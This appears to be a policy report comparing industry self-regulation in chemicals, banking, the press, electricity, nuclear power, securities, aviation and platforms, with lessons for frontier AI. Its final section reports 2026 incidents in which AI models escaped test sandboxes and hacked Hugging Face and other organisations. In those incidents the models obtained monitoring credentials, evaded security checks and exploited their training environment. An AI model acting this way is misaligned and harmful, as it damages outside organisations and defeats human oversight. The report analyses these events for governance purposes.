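The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks took the programme less seriously because they could leave at any time, and that its failings came from the SEC's lack of legal authority.

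This explanation suited Cox, because it put the blame on Congress. The SEC's inspector general had just published a report criticising the agency for missing warning signs at Bear Stearns, according to CBS News' *Will There be an SEC Next Year?*. Bear Stearns had also met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements, so it could have failed even under a supervisor with full legal power to enforce them. Compulsory supervision did not save Washington Mutual either, a large savings bank with a federal regulator that failed the day before Cox's announcement.

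Cox was probably right that an agency is in a weak position if a bank can leave the scheme when it dislikes a demand. But the SEC's staff had more access than most outsiders get under a voluntary scheme, and they failed to act on much of what they learned. Legal powers would have helped only if the staff had been willing to use them.

### The British press: a complaints body without powers

British newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission in 1991, after an official committee under the lawyer David Calcutt recommended giving self-regulation one final chance, with a law to follow if it failed. Two years later, Calcutt reviewed the commission, judged that it had failed and recommended a tribunal backed by law. The government did not create one, which gave editors less reason to fear the next warning.

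A committee of editors wrote the commission's code, and publishers funded the commission through a levy. If a paper broke the code, the commission could require it to publish a critical ruling, but could not impose fines or compel anyone to give evidence.

These limits mattered when journalists at the News of the World, a Sunday newspaper, listened to other people's voicemail. In 2007 a court jailed one of its reporters and a private investigator. The commission made inquiries but did not question the paper's editor, because he had resigned. In 2009 the Guardian reported that the practice had been far more widespread. The commission looked again and reported that it had found no evidence that the News of the World had misled it. It withdrew that report in July 2011, after the Guardian revealed that the News of the World had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl.

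A publisher could also leave the scheme. Northern & Shell, which owned the Daily Express and the Daily Star, stopped paying the levy, and its titles dropped out in January 2011. Readers with a complaint against them could then write to the editor or go to court, which few could afford.

After the Dowler revelations, the government appointed a judge, Brian Leveson, to investigate. He reported in November 2012 that the commission had never really been a regulator. He recommended a form of co-regulation in which the press would set up a new independent body, a separate organisation established by law would check whether that body met certain standards, and publishers who joined would have an advantage over others in legal costs.

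Most large publishers set up their own body, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), in 2014 and never submitted it for that check. IPSO can investigate publishers and fine them up to £1 million, which its predecessor could not. Parliament passed a law on legal costs in 2013, but ministers never brought its main provision into force, and Parliament repealed that provision in 2024.

The press had a serious argument, since a government that controls newspapers can silence its critics. That argument would apply less strongly to testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. But the case shows that a scandal does not always lead to a binding law, even after a public inquiry recommends legal backing.

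### What would carry over to frontier AI

The industries differed in ways that affected how easily anyone could notice a broken promise:

| Industry | Companies involved | What outsiders could measure | How failure came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | About 180 members | Emissions that factories had to report by law | Researchers' analysis, about ten years later |
| Cars | Three associations of manufacturers | Average emissions in an official test | Yearly figures, before the deadline |
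| Investment banks | Five | Whatever SEC staff saw on inspections | Collapse |
| British press | A few national publishers and many smaller ones | Individual complaints | Reporting by a rival newspaper |
| Frontier AI | About a dozen with published frameworks | Mostly results that developers choose or have to disclose | Too early to know |

A small group of companies can agree on rules more easily than 180 chemical companies can, and its members can watch one another. Each also has more to lose if one of them ruins the reputation of the rest. But one departure matters more in a small group, especially if the company that leaves has the most capable model. The SEC's programme failed even though it had only five members. In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, having fewer companies reduces free-riding, but it can also change how much they must offer to prevent a law, so the overall effect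 could go either way.

Responsible Care's record suggests that developers will mostly keep promises that also protect their own business. A developer has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its model, or to stop the model from deleting a customer's files. It gains less from another month of testing for dangers to strangers. A legislature with limited time could leave risks to a developer's business largely to the developer and concentrate on risks to strangers.

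King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because a law already required factories to report their emissions. They concluded that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can investigate individual companies, and warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is one of the harder cases because experts disagree about what to measure and some models can tell when they are being tested. The carmakers' experience suggests that even a good official test becomes less reliable once companies design their products around it.

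Outside auditors may not solve this problem, because the company being audited may still write the standard. The auditors that developers have agreed to hire under the September accord will check whether a company's controls work, which is more than Responsible Care's auditors did.

A voluntary programme's effect is hard to measure when the harm it is meant to prevent is rare. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 304 accidents and still could not estimate Responsible Care's effect precisely. Suppose twelve AI developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster every year. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 30 percent. If a voluntary programme cut each developer's annual risk by 69 percent, as Responsible Care may have done for accidents, that chance would rise to about 69 percent. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the programme worked.

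The carmakers' broken promise did relatively little harm. The shortfall was only grams of CO2 per kilometre, the yearly emissions figures made it visible in advance, and the Commission had time to propose a law. The banks' problems became obvious to the public only when the banks collapsed. A government that relies on voluntary promises from AI developers needs a similar early measure of failure, and a law it is ready to pass when that measure gets worse.

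## What happened in other industries when a regulator stood behind the rules?

Regulators have shared the work of regulation with industry in different ways. In American electricity, an industry body drafts the rules and a federal agency approves them. In aviation, the regulator writes the rules and lets a manufacturer's own employees judge whether its aircraft comply. Such arrangements give the state more power than it had over Responsible Care or the British press, but some have still failed badly.

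### Electricity: adding penalties to voluntary rules

On 9 November 1965, a power failure that began in Ontario cut electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The industry then set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote voluntary reliability rules. Bills to make such rules mandatory were circulating in Congress by 1998, but none passed.

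On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility had failed to cut back. The utility's alarm software had also stopped working, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread, and about 50 million people lost power. American and Canadian investigators found that the utility had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC could not punish it. They recommended making the rules mandatory, and Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, as Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4* recounts.

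The Act put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) behind NERC. FERC describes how a rule now comes about:

1. Anyone can propose a rule, and FERC can order NERC to deal with a particular problem.
2. A team of technical experts writes a draft in meetings that the public can watch.
3. Ten groups vote on it, including generators, transmission operators and large customers. Households have no vote, though they can comment.
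4. If a large enough majority and NERC's board approve the draft, it goes to FERC, which asks for public comments and then accepts or rejects it.

Six regional bodies check compliance for NERC through audits, spot checks and companies' own reports. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, and a company can ask FERC to review a fine before it takes effect.

This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the industry writes its rules collectively. According to FMLink's *FERC approves 83 NERC reliability standards*, FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards that NERC proposed and ordered improvements to 56 of those 83. Its review was therefore more demanding than the routine approval of dust-control plans in coal mining.

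Electricity offers an unusually good before-and-after comparison because the industry and the body writing its rules, NERC, stayed the same while the rules' legal force changed. The change clearly strengthened enforcement. After a 2008 blackout in Florida, the utility Florida Power & Light paid $25 million, a sum NERC could not have demanded five years earlier.

The effect on blackouts is much harder to measure. North America has had no blackout on the scale of the one in 2003 since the first standards became mandatory in 2007, but such blackouts are rare. The previous one was in 1965, 38 years earlier. If they occurred at random, once every 38 years on average, there would be about a 61 percent chance of none in 19 years even if the law had changed nothing. Ordinary power cuts are a poor measure too, because most of them start on local lines, which the federal standards do not cover. The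 standards also do not cover whether a region has enough power stations, which is mainly a matter for the states.

Protecting power plants against cold stayed voluntary long after other grid rules became mandatory. Freezing weather knocked out power plants in Texas in February 2011. FERC and NERC staff recommended that owners protect their plants better, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. In February 2021 plants froze again, millions of people lost power, and more than 200 died. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

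A binding rule might not have prevented the 2021 disaster, because the storm was colder and longer than the one in 2011 and failures in the gas supply made the damage worse. But many owners left a known weakness in place for ten years, and FERC could have ordered NERC to write a standard at any time. Even a regulator with strong powers may achieve little against a danger that no rule covers.

FERC at least has its own information about how the grid performs, so it does not have to wait for the industry to tell it that a standard is inadequate. Its *Recent Highlights* lists a review of the Arctic cold of winter 2026, published that September, and an October staff report on lessons from the year's cybersecurity audits.

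### Nuclear power: inspection by other companies

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened the whole American nuclear industry. Within months, its leaders were creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO board members later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation", according to an NRC transcript. They wanted companies to aim higher than the legal minimum.

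The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants, enforces the law and can shut a plant down. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, has no public powers. It sends teams of experienced operators, including staff from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO keeps its report confidential and gives the plant a rating that affects its insurance. The same presentation describes how INPO can go to the company's board if the problems are not fixed, and how this pressure has led to changes of leadership and even to shutdowns.

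Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, according to the same presentation. Senior executives then reviewed the organisation and gave it more authority.

Companies accept this treatment because any one company's conduct can hurt the others. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support for INPO to their recognition of this. Another meltdown could turn voters against every plant in the country. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must also contribute. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor, so a company with four reactors could owe more than $600 million for another company's accident.

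The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact". He adds that INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but that a non-member plant would be almost impossible to insure.

#### Peach Bottom

Three Mile Island Alert, which campaigns against nuclear power, reports in its *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant* that a December 1984 INPO evaluation of the Pennsylvania plant found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding. The chronology also records that an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls in 1985 and that the NRC charged no violation.

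In March 1987, after a tip-off, the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant shut down. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the chairman and president soon left. The plant did not restart until 1989.

INPO had recognised the decline at Peach Bottom 27 months before the shutdown but could not get the company to reverse it. INPO's criticism had far more effect once the plant was closed and losing money. The NRC had the power to act in 1985, and one of its inspectors had seen an operator asleep, but it did not treat the incident as a sign of a wider problem. The case is evidence against relying on either body alone.

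It also shows the drawback of secrecy. People living near the plant could not read INPO's warning in 1984. Operators may speak more frankly to inspectors if their mistakes will not appear in a newspaper, but if INPO and the NRC both fail to act, nobody else knows enough to complain.

#### Did INPO make plants safer?

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), calls INPO's self-regulation a surprising success, but he considers the NRC essential because it can act when peer pressure fails. American reactors ran at about 56 percent of capacity in 1980 and about 88 percent in 2000. The increase suggests better management, because badly run plants tend to break down more often.

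Capacity is a poor measure of meltdown risk, however, and other things besides INPO affected it. The NRC rewrote many of its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained twenty years of experience. Every American company with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so researchers could not compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. The case for INPO rests mainly on Rees's interviews and case studies, which explain well how it influenced companies but cannot show how many accidents it prevented.

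The model may also be hard to copy. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). Oil companies compete for the same drilling sites and guard their technology, whereas most nuclear utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies and lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants.

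### Securities: the price-fixing scandal of the 1990s

American securities dealers have regulated one another under federal supervision since 1939, when they organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) under a law passed the year before. In 2007 the NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body funded by an industry that makes and enforces rules for its members under a public regulator's supervision. The SEC, which also ran the voluntary programme for investment banks, supervises FINRA.

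FINRA oversees more than 3,300 firms, according to *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. A firm must join FINRA to deal in securities with the public. FINRA can fine a member, make it repay customers, suspend it or bar it. The member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

To change a rule, FINRA needs approval from its own board and usually from the SEC. According to FINRA, the SEC publishes the proposal for comment and generally has up to 240 days to decide. For example, FINRA filed a new rule on borrowing by day traders on 29 December 2025, and the SEC approved it 106 days later, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026). Minor changes take effect at once, but Thomas notes that the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

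#### How dealers kept prices apart

The NASD's worst failure concerned Nasdaq, the stock market that it both owned and regulated. Dealers there offered to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and they kept the difference, called the spread. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, so the smallest usual spread should have been 12.5 cents. But for many stocks they avoided odd eighths, quoting $20.25 or $20.50, for example, but never $20.375. This made the smallest spread 25 cents.

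A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $125 if the spread was 12.5 cents and $250 if it was 25 cents. The SEC found that about 78 percent of the more than 1,900 domestic Nasdaq stocks priced above $10 followed the even-eighths pattern. Dealers who offered customers a better price sometimes received angry telephone calls, and other dealers refused to trade with them.

The NASD had plenty of warning:

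- In June 1990 its trading committee discussed the practice, which one member called an "ethic". The committee decided to leave the matter to a trade association.
- In June 1992 a senior executive circulated a memo describing the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads. He recommended protecting those dealers.
- In August 1993 the magazine *Forbes* reported the angry calls. The same executive told colleagues that he believed this part of the report.
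- In May 1994 the press reported a study by two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, who suggested that dealers were tacitly colluding. The NASD denied it publicly and commissioned research to discredit the study.

In an earlier contract with an outside economist, the NASD reserved the right to block publication of his research for a payment of $1,000.

Dealers held most of the power in the NASD, which was supposed to police them, and dominated the committees that proposed trading rules and decided which firms to discipline. The SEC concluded that by leaving the problem to the industry, the NASD had relied on the people with "the least incentive" to solve it. Braithwaite had cited the NASD's frequent inspections in favour of industry inspectors, but such inspections do little good if the inspectors' superiors do not want to find a particular problem.

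#### What ended it

Press reports in May 1994 brought the first change. Within days, dealers in several large stocks, including Microsoft, began using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Christie and Schultz had been able to study the problem without anyone's permission because Nasdaq's prices were available to researchers.

The SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn. Its staff listened to thousands of hours of recorded calls between traders, which no outside economist could have obtained. In August 1996 the SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to use professional hearing officers in disciplinary cases and to spend $100 million over five years on supervision and enforcement. The NASD had already separated its regulatory work from the running of Nasdaq and given people from outside the industry a majority on its board.

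The Justice Department brought its own case against 24 dealers, according to the Federal Register. Investors also sued, and brokerages agreed to pay about $1.01 billion in total, the Los Angeles Times reported in *30 Brokerages Agree to Pay $1 Billion to Settle Class-Action Suit*.

In January 1997 the SEC began to introduce its own rules to let customers' orders compete directly with dealers' quotes. Barclay, Christie and colleagues (1999) found in *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths* that spreads fell sharply and market quality did not suffer. This is some of the best evidence from any of these industries, because the researchers could compare prices before and after the change. But it supports direct regulation more than self-regulation, because the reform came from the SEC and made it harder for dealers to keep spreads wide, whether or not the NASD was supervising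 them.

The SEC accepted part of the blame because it oversaw the NASD. Before 1975 it could do little to a self-regulatory organization except write rules itself or cancel the organization's registration, which would have left the market without its main regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite warned about this kind of gap between a polite request and a drastic penalty. By 1996 the SEC had milder sanctions and used them, but this was six years after the trading committee's discussion.

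#### Who supervises the supervisor?

Congress requires its auditor, GAO, to review the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years. GAO found that the SEC had begun 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, on subjects such as conflicts of interest. But the SEC considered the detailed findings sensitive, so GAO left them out of the public version of its report. The public therefore knows that the SEC inspects FINRA, but has to rely on the SEC and GAO to judge how well FINRA performs.

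American courts have also limited what an industry body can do alone. FINRA tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast procedure that allowed the SEC to review the decision only after it took effect. In November 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. According to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024), the court reasoned that expulsion would force the firm out of business, because every dealer must belong to FINRA, and that later review would "almost always be too little too late". The ruling was preliminary, and one judge would have gone further.

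In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. On the same day FINRA proposed rules that would give firms more time to seek SEC review of certain sanctions, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025). At least in the United States, a private body with compulsory membership therefore needs an active public regulator overseeing it, for legal as well as practical reasons.

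### Aviation: Boeing employees working for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can use it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this authority while the company worked on the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff.

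This arrangement has advantages. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA can concentrate on what is new or dangerous. American airlines also became very safe while the FAA relied on delegation. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person.

Delegation depends on the company's employees telling the FAA what it needs to know, and with the 737 MAX some did not. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after this happened, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

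In its preliminary findings, the House Transportation Committee (2020) described "inherent conflicts of interest" among the authorised representatives, whom Boeing paid. Business Jet Traveler reports two examples from the committee's work:

- In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing about MCAS activating repeatedly and about faulty sensors. The concerns did not reach the FAA or lead to an adequate change in the design.
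- Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to such a failure within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. Representatives who knew this did not tell the FAA.

Boeing was also hurrying to compete with Airbus's A320neo. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists pressure to keep costs down and stay on schedule among the five main causes the committee identified.

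Missing information explains only part of the FAA's failure. After the first 737 MAX crash, the agency estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years, or about one every three years, if Boeing left MCAS unchanged, Good Morning America reported. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

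The committee's final report found that Boeing "failed in its design and development of the MAX" and that the FAA failed to oversee the company, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. Only the committee's Democratic majority endorsed the report, but its most damaging evidence came from Boeing's and the FAA's own documents. The report covers one aircraft, so it explains how delegation can fail but not how often it does.

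The sanctions on Boeing were severe once they came. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and in January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. Only about $244 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest compensated airlines. Boeing can hardly have doubted that the FAA could ground an aircraft. The threat failed to protect passengers because Boeing's managers did not expect a crash, and penalties deter people less when they think nothing will go wrong.

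Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers may not interfere with authorised representatives. The FAA has also become more willing to use intermediate sanctions. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the agency capped Boeing's monthly production of the aircraft. The cap hurt Boeing without depriving airlines of planes they already had.

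### Online platforms: a voluntary code acquires a law

The EU's disinformation code has moved from self-regulation to co-regulation with almost no change in its wording. Online platforms and advertisers agreed the first version in 2018. The Commission reviewed it in 2020 and found that companies applied it inconsistently and that it lacked clear measures of success. Signatories adopted a much stronger version in 2022, with 43 commitments and 128 specific measures, according to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation website. These include keeping advertising money away from people who spread disinformation.

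The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce certain risks to society, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation asked for it to become an official code of conduct under the Act, and the European Commission agreed in February 2025. Its announcement, *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), lists Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok among the companies involved.

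The change took effect on 1 July 2025. The code is still voluntary, but European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* classes it as a co-regulatory instrument. It now has two links to the law:

- A large platform that follows the code fully can offer this as evidence that it is reducing risk. EUbusiness reports only that the authorities "may" accept it, much as the AI Office may accept compliance with the AI Code of Practice.
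- Auditors must check whether the platform has kept its commitments under the code, as part of a yearly audit that the Act already required. ANCOM, the Romanian regulator, describes these audits as independent, though each platform pays for its own.

#### Leaving the code

Twitter, now called X, withdrew from the code in May 2023, three months before the Act's duties began to apply to the largest platforms. X was the notable exception when the other major platforms moved to the new arrangement in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part*.

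Under the 2018 code, X would have faced no further action after leaving, but it still had to comply with the Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for misleading users with its blue verification badges, keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The decision shows that a company cannot escape the law by rejecting a voluntary code, but the Commission did not fine X for abandoning the code's more demanding promises or for failing to reduce disinformation.

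Companies can also leave a code in part. In January 2025, just before the code gained its new status, Google told the Commission that it would drop the commitments on fact-checking. The commitments it kept became more enforceable, but they covered less of what Google did. A government that gives legal weight to existing promises should expect companies to withdraw some of them first.

It is too early to measure the effect of the change. In 2026 the European Commission announced platforms' reports for July to December 2025, the first six months under the new arrangement. The platforms write these reports themselves, and there is no agreed measure of how much disinformation exists. Because the code's text hardly changed in 2025, researchers might eventually learn something by comparing platforms' behaviour before and after, but they would have to separate the effect of the audits from changes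 in politics, company ownership and the technology for producing false material.

### What separates success from failure

Four conditions help explain these results: a credible sanction, information that does not depend on the company, the risk that one firm's accident will hurt the others, and negative consequences for firms that leave.

| Condition | Electricity since 2007 | Nuclear power | Nasdaq before 1996 | Boeing 737 MAX | Disinformation code since 2025 |
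|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible sanction | Large daily fines | Shutdown by the NRC, or dearer insurance | Available, but slow to arrive | Grounding | Large fines, but under the Act and not the code |
| Independent information | Audits and FERC's own reviews | Inspectors from INPO and the NRC | Published prices, which outsiders analysed | Too little, because Boeing staff did much of the checking | Audits that platforms pay for |
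| Shared exposure | High, because blackouts spread | High, through public opinion and shared liability | Low, because dealers shared the profits | Low, because Airbus could gain customers | Low |
| Cost of leaving | A company must leave the industry | Insurance becomes very hard to get | A firm must leave the industry | A manufacturer cannot sell aircraft without certification | A platform loses one way to show compliance |
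| Evidence on results | Case studies, with too few large blackouts to count | Case studies, with no non-members to compare | Measured prices | Investigation of one aircraft | Mostly platforms' own reports |

Legal power is the least informative of the four, because regulators also had plenty of it in the cases that failed. The FAA could ground any aircraft in the country, and the SEC could investigate the NASD whenever it liked. The 2003 blackout and Peach Bottom show that the power to impose sanctions was necessary, but having it did not ensure that regulators used it in time.

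Access to information explains more of the difference. Nasdaq's dealers lost their advantage once people who did not work for them looked at the prices. At Boeing, the people who understood the danger had to choose between their employer and the agency they were supposed to represent. But information is not enough either. The NRC's inspector saw the sleeping operator, and the FAA calculated the risk of further crashes. In both cases, the regulator needed to stop a valuable activity in response to a warning, before it was certain of the danger.

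An industry body can be a good guard against accidents but a poor one against practices that benefit every member at the customer's expense. Nuclear companies wanted to catch one another's mistakes because an accident at one would hurt them all, whereas Nasdaq's dealers all profited from one another's misconduct and wanted to conceal it. This weakness is most obvious with rules on competition and prices, but it could also affect a safety test that every company would like to shorten.

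Leaving was nearly impossible in electricity and securities. This gave the rules great force, but it also meant that unfairness by the body applying them, which Alpine alleged, could do more harm. INPO took a middle course by linking membership to insurance. The disinformation code is the easiest of the five to leave, so its success depends heavily on how strictly the Commission enforces the law behind it.

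These cases are not a controlled test of the four conditions. They are well known partly because something went wrong, and no one writes an inquiry report when an arrangement prevents accidents. The conditions also tend to occur together. Electricity and nuclear power both have strong regulators and accidents that harm the whole industry, so it is impossible to tell from their records which matters more.

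The EU's AI Code of Practice has a sanction behind it but does little to expose developers to the consequences of one another's failures. A disaster caused by one developer could bring stricter rules for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but a rival might also pick up the customers who left. No law makes AI developers help pay for one another's accidents, so they have less reason than nuclear companies to send experienced staff to inspect a competitor.

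## What did each model deliver when AI models broke into outside systems in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their AI models had entered outside organisations' real computer systems during tests or while working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nobody had told the models to attack these organisations. In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no incidents. Meta had disclosed an incident by late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Google had disclosed one by the end of September.

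The best-documented case is the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The damage was limited, but Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) notes that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm.

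| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models in testing are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises another alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent it cannot identify |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
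| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

### What OpenAI's framework required

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests much like the one that went wrong. For that test, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking.

Most of the safeguards in OpenAI's framework apply at release, and only a model at the Critical level needs them during development. OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased internal research model. That model attacked a real company without human help, but the Critical threshold refers to many well-defended critical systems, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the model had not reached it. The framework also has no separate threshold for models that act against human control.

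The framework promises round-the-clock monitoring for High models. OpenAI had a monitoring tool, and it worked on 27 June. But monitoring is of little use if staff can see an alert and carry on. The agents also obtained the tool's credentials. OpenAI later conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI could therefore have kept every promise in its framework and still let this happen.

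### The warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-ins. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries part of the story, describes their worry that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but relied on the employees' account for its claim that OpenAI added no safeguards afterwards.

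OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company took every safety report and concern seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and acted promptly when outside researchers reported flaws. He added that it had slowed some of its AI development and needed to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). But the employees' warning had reached the executives, so they did not lack a channel in this case.

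Employees also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security made many everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). If the employees are right, Altman may have had little part in the decisions that mattered here, even though the framework gives him the final say on risk unless he delegates it.

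### What the companies told the public

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face's announcement. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, complained that by 29 July Hugging Face had issued a 23-page report and OpenAI only seven bullet points. Two days later, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more affected organisations than it first announced.

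According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers, which its own Safety and Security Committee would oversee. It published the report 36 days after its first announcement. The report was more candid than the bullet points had suggested. In it, for example, OpenAI admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent assessment the same day. They found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid humans.

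No law required OpenAI to publish any of this, so the report counts in favour of self-regulation. But OpenAI's record on two earlier incidents, both in May, is weaker. Its agents used DseWiki, a German-language website, as a message board and attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki incident only on 5 September, the day after a report about it appeared, and the RubyGems attack was not public until outside researchers revealed it on 11 September.

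Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It still judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

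Anthropic called its own product reckless, which a company trying only to protect its reputation is unlikely to have done. But Anthropic chose the evidence and reached the verdict itself, and outsiders would most want to check its finding about concealment. The four cases also leave out a separate incident that British government testers reported.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

Herbosch (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public about the Hugging Face break-in. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. If that is right, OpenAI told European officials about the break-in before the public knew, even though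 those officials could not yet fine anyone for failing to report.

The AI Office learned of the May incidents in different ways. On 7 September, the Commission said it had received an incident report about the website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before confirming it publicly. The Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems. The AI Office nevertheless knew of the attack and was in contact with the company. The Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

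It is also unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face test. It may not have, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and its reporting duty applies to models on the market, as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. However, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's models ended up in another company's servers, although OpenAI had planned a closed test. MLex (2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, asked the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption.

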